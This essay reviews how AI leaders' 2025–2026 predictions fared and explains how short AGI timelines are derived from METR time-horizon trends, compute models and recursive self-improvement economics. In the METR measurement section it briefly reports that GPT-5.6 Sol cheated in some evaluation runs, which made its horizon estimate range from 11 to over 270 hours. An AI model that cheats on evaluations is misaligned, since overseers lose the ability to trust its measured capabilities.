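### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September that year. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...", which is only a claim about what was possible.

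Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant code in general, AI was writing nowhere near 90% of it by September, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critical forum post. The post also quotes his later defence that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When pressed, he said it was true "on many teams, not uniformly".

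Anthropic's own figures don't clearly support even the narrower claim. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Eight months after Amodei's deadline, people may still have been writing almost a fifth of that code, nearly twice the share he had predicted. Counting single-use scripts as well might bring AI's share closer to his prediction. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff committed, and a larger share of their single-use scripts.

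Greenblatt also doubts that the share of code written by AI is worth predicting. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster when it probably wrote most of their code. Both can be true because typing code is only part of a programmer's job. If a programmer spends 30% of her week typing code and the rest deciding what to build, checking it and talking to colleagues, an AI that typed all the code instantly would make her 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times, as productive. Amodei's 90% prediction could therefore have been correct while programmers still had plenty of work.

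### Musk and Altman on 2025

In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Nobody had agreed on how to test this or who would judge it. Chatbots could already supply more facts than any person at the time, so on a generous reading the prediction was already true.

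The prediction failed on any ordinary reading. GPT-5, released in August 2025, still scored far below a well-educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Musk's older deadline of April 2026 also passed without such a system.

Sam Altman made a more careful prediction in January 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) lists his claim that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The words "might" and "first" make this prediction easy to fulfill. Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents in 2025, so the part about joining the workforce seems fair.

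The second half of Altman's prediction, about changing companies' output, is doubtful. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. But assisting with that share of tasks is far from changing the output of companies in general, though some software firms may have met Altman's description.

Altman said on a podcast in summer 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with software businesses "up for grabs right away", and he blamed the delay on the economy's inertia. He was admitting that he had misjudged how fast people would change their habits, not how fast AI would improve. At about the same time, he told TIME that OpenAI would have AGI by the end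 of the year.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, described these as internal goals and said OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong about" the dates (quoted by Greenblatt).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, the intern. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

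This is the clearest case of an AI company meeting an ambitious date, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that among four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully, more than half needed human intervention. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share of all tasks the agents completed alone must be even lower. For example, if they succeeded at 80% of the tasks, they completed fewer than 40% without help.

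Needing help doesn't disqualify the system, since human interns need it too. But tasks of four to eight hours take at most one working day, and the definition requires tasks of a few days. Agents that usually need help on the shorter tasks would probably need it more often on the longer ones. The announcement is decent evidence that OpenAI's research tools improved about as fast as it had planned, and weaker evidence that they could do an intern's job.

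### Anthropic's "country of geniuses"

Anthropic made the boldest prediction that is now falling due, though its wording has varied. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post about that submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, where he had described 2026 only as a possibility.

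The submission also says that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt suggests this wording implies a probability of perhaps 80%.

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is demanding. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a remote worker does, and work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. It would also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic compares it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

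In November 2025 Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance of happening by early 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and proposed a test. The prediction is clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of these things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help
- do the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most fields
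- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

By that test, the prediction has about seven months left. Greenblatt also wanted to check it sooner, but Anthropic hadn't said what to expect in 2026 if the prediction was right. He therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, following the sequence of events in the *AI 2027* scenario but compressing it into about 60% of the time.

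| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | All, or virtually all, research engineering |
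| February 2027 | Not given | All, or virtually all, AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast.

The best evidence about what happened comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that is right, by October Anthropic was well ahead of the September row. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people can badly misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

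METR found a much smaller change in the models themselves. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The gap between the two figures is less surprising given Greenblatt's earlier estimate that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR also found that human researchers were still in control, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. AI is therefore unlikely to have taken over virtually all research engineering by the end of December.

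Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure in public models. Judging the prediction next July may therefore be harder than Greenblatt hoped.

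Anthropic's prediction looks best in mathematics. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is doing work that would make any mathematician famous, even if Levent Alpöge deserves some of the credit. But the prediction covers most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that in October 2026, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He thought that figure should have been above 95%. But a single such discovery is far less than the prediction requires, and about two in five staff, who were best placed to judge Claude, didn't expect one.

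Anthropic's more recent claims are more modest than its talk of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. In its stock-market filing, it says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to make overall progress about twice as fast. A company that had such a data centre would presumably have passed that threshold some time ago. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

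Anthropic will probably miss its date, but Greenblatt, who was sceptical of that date, underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026. Extrapolating METR's trend, he expected AI to complete three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, and it did so in April. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached that in July 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to provide a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

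A miss would also be only weak evidence about which forecaster is better. If Anthropic gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving on time and Greenblatt gave it 6%, they gave 50% and 94% chances that it wouldn't. A miss would therefore favour Greenblatt by less than two to one, while success would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one. Greenblatt himself says that one failed prediction at 50% shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. He asks Anthropic to admit the miss and publish forecasts for the steps along the way.

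The submission also forecasts that by 2027, training a single leading model will take networked computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts of power. This forecast will be simpler to check.

### Revenue and users

Companies' business forecasts are easier to score, because accountants count money and nobody has to define intelligence. They also show errors in both directions.

Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. An annualised rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a whole year, so it exaggerates how far growth in a single quarter exceeded the plan. Growing 80 times in a year means tripling each quarter (80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0), while growing tenfold means multiplying by about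 1.8 each quarter. Anthropic therefore grew far faster than planned, and ended the quarter about 1.7 times as big as expected.

Growth then slowed but still beat the plan. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's sales doubled in the second quarter, a rate that would multiply them by 16 over a year. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

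Anthropic's shortage of capacity doesn't show that Amodei privately expected only tenfold growth, though. A company that buys too few chips turns customers away, but one that buys too many could go bankrupt, so he had good reason to plan for less growth than he thought possible.

OpenAI's business has grown more slowly than it hoped. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users later than planned. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion less than the company had projected, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion. At that rate, revenue would nearly double in a year, which is fast for a company of that size but was not enough to keep up with Anthropic.

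OpenAI's revenue fell short of its projections, but its combined revenue with Anthropic reached the superforecasters' estimate several months early. Anthropic probably won some of the customers OpenAI had counted on. A company's revenue forecast is partly a guess about its rivals, so a miss can be bad for the company without indicating slow progress in AI as a whole.

### Does six months mean six to 18?

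Under Todd's rule, the wait could be up to three times as long as the leader said. If the same ratio applies to longer waits, the claims above would be adjusted as follows.

| Claim | Promised date | Latest date under the rule | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | September 2026 | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
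| Musk: AI more intelligent than any human | End of 2025 | Late 2027 | Not met |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Around the end of 2027 | Agents at work; the effect on output is doubtful |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Mid-2028 | Met on time, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | Not met so far |

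The rule holds, but mostly because it is so lenient. Amodei's claim is the only one in the table whose extra time has run out, so it is the only full test of the rule. Anthropic came close to 90% within that time if the claim was about its own merged code. If he meant everyone's code, the rule probably fails the test.

Todd's comparison has the same problem. It covers about 18 months of progress, so when he wrote, the time the rule allows had run out only for six-month predictions made around April 2025 or earlier. Later predictions that haven't come true yet could still do so in the time allowed.

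The choice of claims matters just as much. Todd's evidence is mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, the areas where AI has improved fastest. Benchmark results don't cover claims such as Altman's about the disruption of software businesses. Lists of famous misses, meanwhile, omit predictions that came true, and the less prominent ones are easy to forget. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee this year's progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In August 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years an AI might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation, and few people who have used a 2026 chatbot would say he exaggerated.

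The leaders may also have just been optimistic in a year of fast progress, as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament may have been. Inside knowledge might make company leaders' predicted dates more accurate than general optimism would, but we can't tell from 18 months of unusually fast progress.

The rule that "six months means six to 18" is most uncertain for longer-range predictions, where people would most like to use it. It could mean that the wait may be up to three times as long as predicted, or that it may be up to a year longer, whatever its predicted length. Both readings give the same range for six-month predictions. For Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, the first gives a latest date of 2030 or 2031, and the second gives late 2027 or early 2028. The predictions that have come due are too few and too short-range to show which reading is right.

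## How are short timelines derived from measured trends?

Most numerical arguments for AGI within a few years start from a trend that METR has measured. The length of the software tasks that the best AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans, has doubled every few months. Forecasters extend this trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year, then judge how close an AI that could do them would be to AGI. Extending the trend is simple arithmetic, and forecasters disagree much more about whether the trend will hold and how long the tasks must be to indicate AGI.

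### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

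METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. It used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, because one very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

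chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

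If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. It has a 12% chance of completing a 160-hour task, and on the same curve its 99% horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so nobody has checked that part of the curve.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

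That mixture helps explain the curve's gentle slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple *half-life* model, in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Under this model, the agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, as expected if tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

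### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The table gives its estimates for five models, then METR's later measurements of two more.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
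| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

(In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long, so the January figures for the newest models are a little high.)

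The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 197 days for models since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. At those rates, it would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth in a year.

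Progress has already outpaced the slowest rate, the 2019–2025 trend. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a member of METR's staff calculated that this trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring.

The recent rate might not last either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) links the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as total spending, so the post predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Even so, it says the current rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

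Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides a second measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that both measures draw on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. METR ties difficulty to human working time. Epoch AI doesn't, so it can combine many more benchmarks, but a point on its index has no everyday meaning.

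Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and estimates the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The speed-up in METR's data is therefore unlikely to be specific to METR's tasks. It could still be specific to tests that a computer can score, since both measures rely heavily on them.

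The two measures also give similar rates. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose 24 points while the horizon doubled 5.9 times, or about once for every four points. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three and a half months. Converting Astra's score this way gives a 50% horizon of roughly 64 hours, but this estimate is based on only two models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such conversions greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks.

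### Extending the trend to a month and a year

If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches a length L is

wait = d × log₂(L / h₀)

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes when METR added it on 8 May 2026. From there, it would take 5.75 doublings to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and 9.33 to reach a year (about 2,000 hours).

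| Task length at 80% success | Doublings needed | Every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day (8 hours) | 1.37 | September 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| A week (40 hours) | 3.69 | March 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| A month (167 hours) | 5.75 | September 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 9.33 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

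*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trends to the same four task lengths. It describes the results as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products. The same caveat applies to the table. The table also shows that a small disagreement about the doubling time matters more for longer tasks. The fastest and slowest columns are five months apart for a day's work, but more than three years apart for a year's work.

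LEAP's panellists expected much slower progress than any column in the table shows. In spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

Their shorter-term forecasts look close to the old trend. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the experts' median forecast, and superforecasters said 3.5. But experts put an eight-hour horizon as late as 2030, so they must have expected growth to fall well below even the old rate.

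The dates depend just as much on how demanding the threshold is. Doubling the required task length adds one doubling time, while accepting 50% success instead of 80% removes more than two. At 50% success, the trend starts from 16 hours. If task length then doubles every four months, it reaches one month in June 2027, ten months earlier than in the table.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argues that an AI would necessarily be better than humans at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries if it outperformed most knowledgeable people who had a month to do a task. His argument concerns all kinds of month-long tasks, whereas METR's measurements cover mainly software.

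METR has found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some other kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, it is ten doublings behind. AI that could do a year of software work in June 2029 would then not be able to do a year of the other work until late 2032. If horizons double every seven months, the dates are October 2031 for software and August 2037 for the other work. For those who define AGI as having *all* human cognitive abilities, as Hassabis does, the slowest field matters more than software.

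Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50% horizon themselves in March 2025. Their central estimate for when it would reach one month was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster 2024–2025 trend continued, they gave it about an even chance of reaching one month by the end of 2027. So far, horizons have stayed closer to the faster trend.

### How measurement errors move the dates

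Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes most of the long tasks, the few it fails largely determine its horizon, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. METR called its tasks "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

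In June 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

Most errors in the level of a horizon matter less than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler examined uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats these times as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. In the original study, professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, so many tasks were harder than their official lengths imply. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

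ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times on a task. This error raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, which shifts the dates by less than five months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible bias, that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, remains untested. If it did, those tasks would take an average professional longer than recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

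The estimates also depend on whose time METR measures. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Kwa and colleagues found that AI's success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A task that takes a newcomer a month could therefore take someone who knows the software well one to four days. If those ratios hold for longer projects, an AI that can do a newcomer's month-long task would need two to four more doublings to do a month of an experienced employee's work.

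Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling in task length is an equal gain in ability. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Improving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

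GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat stretch, so trends that start with it include some easy doublings. But these can't explain the fast growth in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the 30-minute mark, and the horizon still doubled 2.4 times in the nine months between it and Claude Opus 4.5, or about once every 3.7 months. The finding is a bigger problem for the extrapolation, because there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a day and a year.

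METR began to fill that gap in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published the group's latest update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

### The AI Futures model

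The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons to estimate a probability distribution for when AI will reach certain milestones. The main one is the *automated coder*, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point and still be much better off with both, because the definition only requires that losing the AI would be worse than losing the engineers.

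A straight-line extrapolation predicts task length directly from the date. The AI Futures model instead uses *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters use time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then estimate when a company will have that much.

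A forecast based on effective compute can allow for changes in the speed of progress. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the horizon about three times, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The horizon then doubles every four months, as in the table. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028 because chips or money run short, the horizon will have doubled five times by then, to about 100 hours. The remaining 4.3 doublings to a year of work will take eight months each, which moves the forecast date from mid-2029 to late 2030.

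In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. One reason they gave was their switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, whose new tasks cut the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Some of the change in their forecasts therefore came from a different test rather than new models. Their August update shortened the timelines only slightly.

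The forecasts changed much more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

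They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The report's 1.9-fold acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, and The Indian Express gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, with the interval giving a range of 1.4 to 2.7 months. Zvi Mowshowitz read the report but disagreed with the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

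### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

The model behind the original *AI 2027* scenario gave considerable weight to a curve that steepens as it goes, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10 × d, however large n gets. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Starting from May 2026, AI would be able to do year-long tasks in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029, and tasks of any length by September 2029.

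The blogger titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), partly because the resulting date barely depends on how good AI is today. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon had been 3.1 seconds instead of 3.1 hours, AI would reach year-long tasks almost four years later at a steady four months per doubling, but only 11 months later on the steepening curve. The forecast's short timeline therefore comes from the assumed curve, not from METR's measurements.

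Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms but defended the idea that growth could be faster than exponential. The main argument is that an AI able to do everything people can do would not start failing at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about AGI. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if AGI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

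This is a good argument that the curve will steepen eventually, but it gives no reason to think that it has started to, or that each doubling takes 10% less time. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but over two years a one-time speedup, such as the one from reinforcement learning, would look much like the start of a continuous acceleration.

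### Why the ranges are so wide

Lifland says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline of *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have since added a note saying that, by publication, their medians were somewhat later than the scenario's timeline.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 ranges for superintelligence, described earlier, were each well over a century wide, while Kwa and colleagues' interval for when AI could do month-long software tasks was only about two years. These figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. The two-year interval covers noise in the data and some choices in the analysis, and assumes that the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues say most of their real uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts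 about how far the test results apply elsewhere.

Nearly all of the extra width is on the late side. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that, in the model, growth in computing power and in the human workforce slows in later years. If AI doesn't reach a milestone during the current rapid expansion, each later step takes longer. Evidence for longer timelines could therefore make the forecasters less certain, because it would spread their probability over more of those slow years.

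### Biological anchors

The most influential quantitative forecast before anyone had measured time horizons was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the brain as a starting point to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then estimated when someone would be able to afford it.

She couldn't measure the first quantity, so she estimated it from several *biological anchors*. One of the lowest is the computation a human brain does while growing up. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between are based on how much training a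 neural network with roughly the brain's capacity might need.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, whereas a month of work and a year of work differ by only a factor of 12. If the effective compute that a company can afford grows tenfold every two years, it takes 34 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest, or 17 years if it grows tenfold every year. The choice of anchor can therefore affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about chips or budgets.

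A great advantage of METR's approach is that researchers can check the trend against each new model's results. No test result from 2021 could have shown which of Cotra's biological anchors was right. But Cotra's approach directly accounts for the fact that progress depends on resources that can run short, which a line through METR's data leaves out.

The AI Futures model combines the two approaches. Like Cotra's model, it accounts for computing power, but it uses measured time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. Its short timelines therefore don't depend on biology, but they do depend on a judgment about how long a horizon is enough, which METR can't measure. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of models that project from computing power now fall in the 2030s.

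## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to bring AGI forward?

AI already speeds up parts of AI research, which could bring AGI forward by some years. Forecasts of AGI by 2027 or 2028 often make the stronger assumption that each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. The best estimate from 2026 is that this feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the estimate is so rough that a small change in its assumptions reverses it.

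### The feedback argument

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*. The modern argument can start with weaker AI systems that take over a growing share of AI research and produce better software (algorithms, code and training data). The same chips can then run more and better AI researchers, which improve the software again. A company can use better software almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build.

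Good was too confident, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a standard economic model of innovation to weigh the two effects. Let S be the level of AI software, so that doubling S halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Let R be research input, which for now means the amount of research labour. Then, for some constant k,

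growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here λ is the return to research input. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

With human researchers, R has to keep rising just to hold the growth rate steady, as it has in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling S lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S, and the growth rate of S varies as

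S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

If λ exceeds β, progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or people, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady rate, and if β is larger, it slows.

The table shows how long ten years' worth of software progress at today's pace would take if AI did all the research from now on and nobody added chips. It assumes that software currently improves threefold a year.

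| λ − β | Years needed | Pace at the end, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 79 | 1/27 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 10 | The same |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 243 times |

(For d = λ − β, the wait is (1 − 3^(−10d)) / (d × ln 3) years, except when d is zero.)

Moving from −0.1 to 0.1 shortens the wait from 18 years to six. The top rows show longer waits than any real forecast because companies keep buying chips, but they illustrate how little the loop would add by itself.

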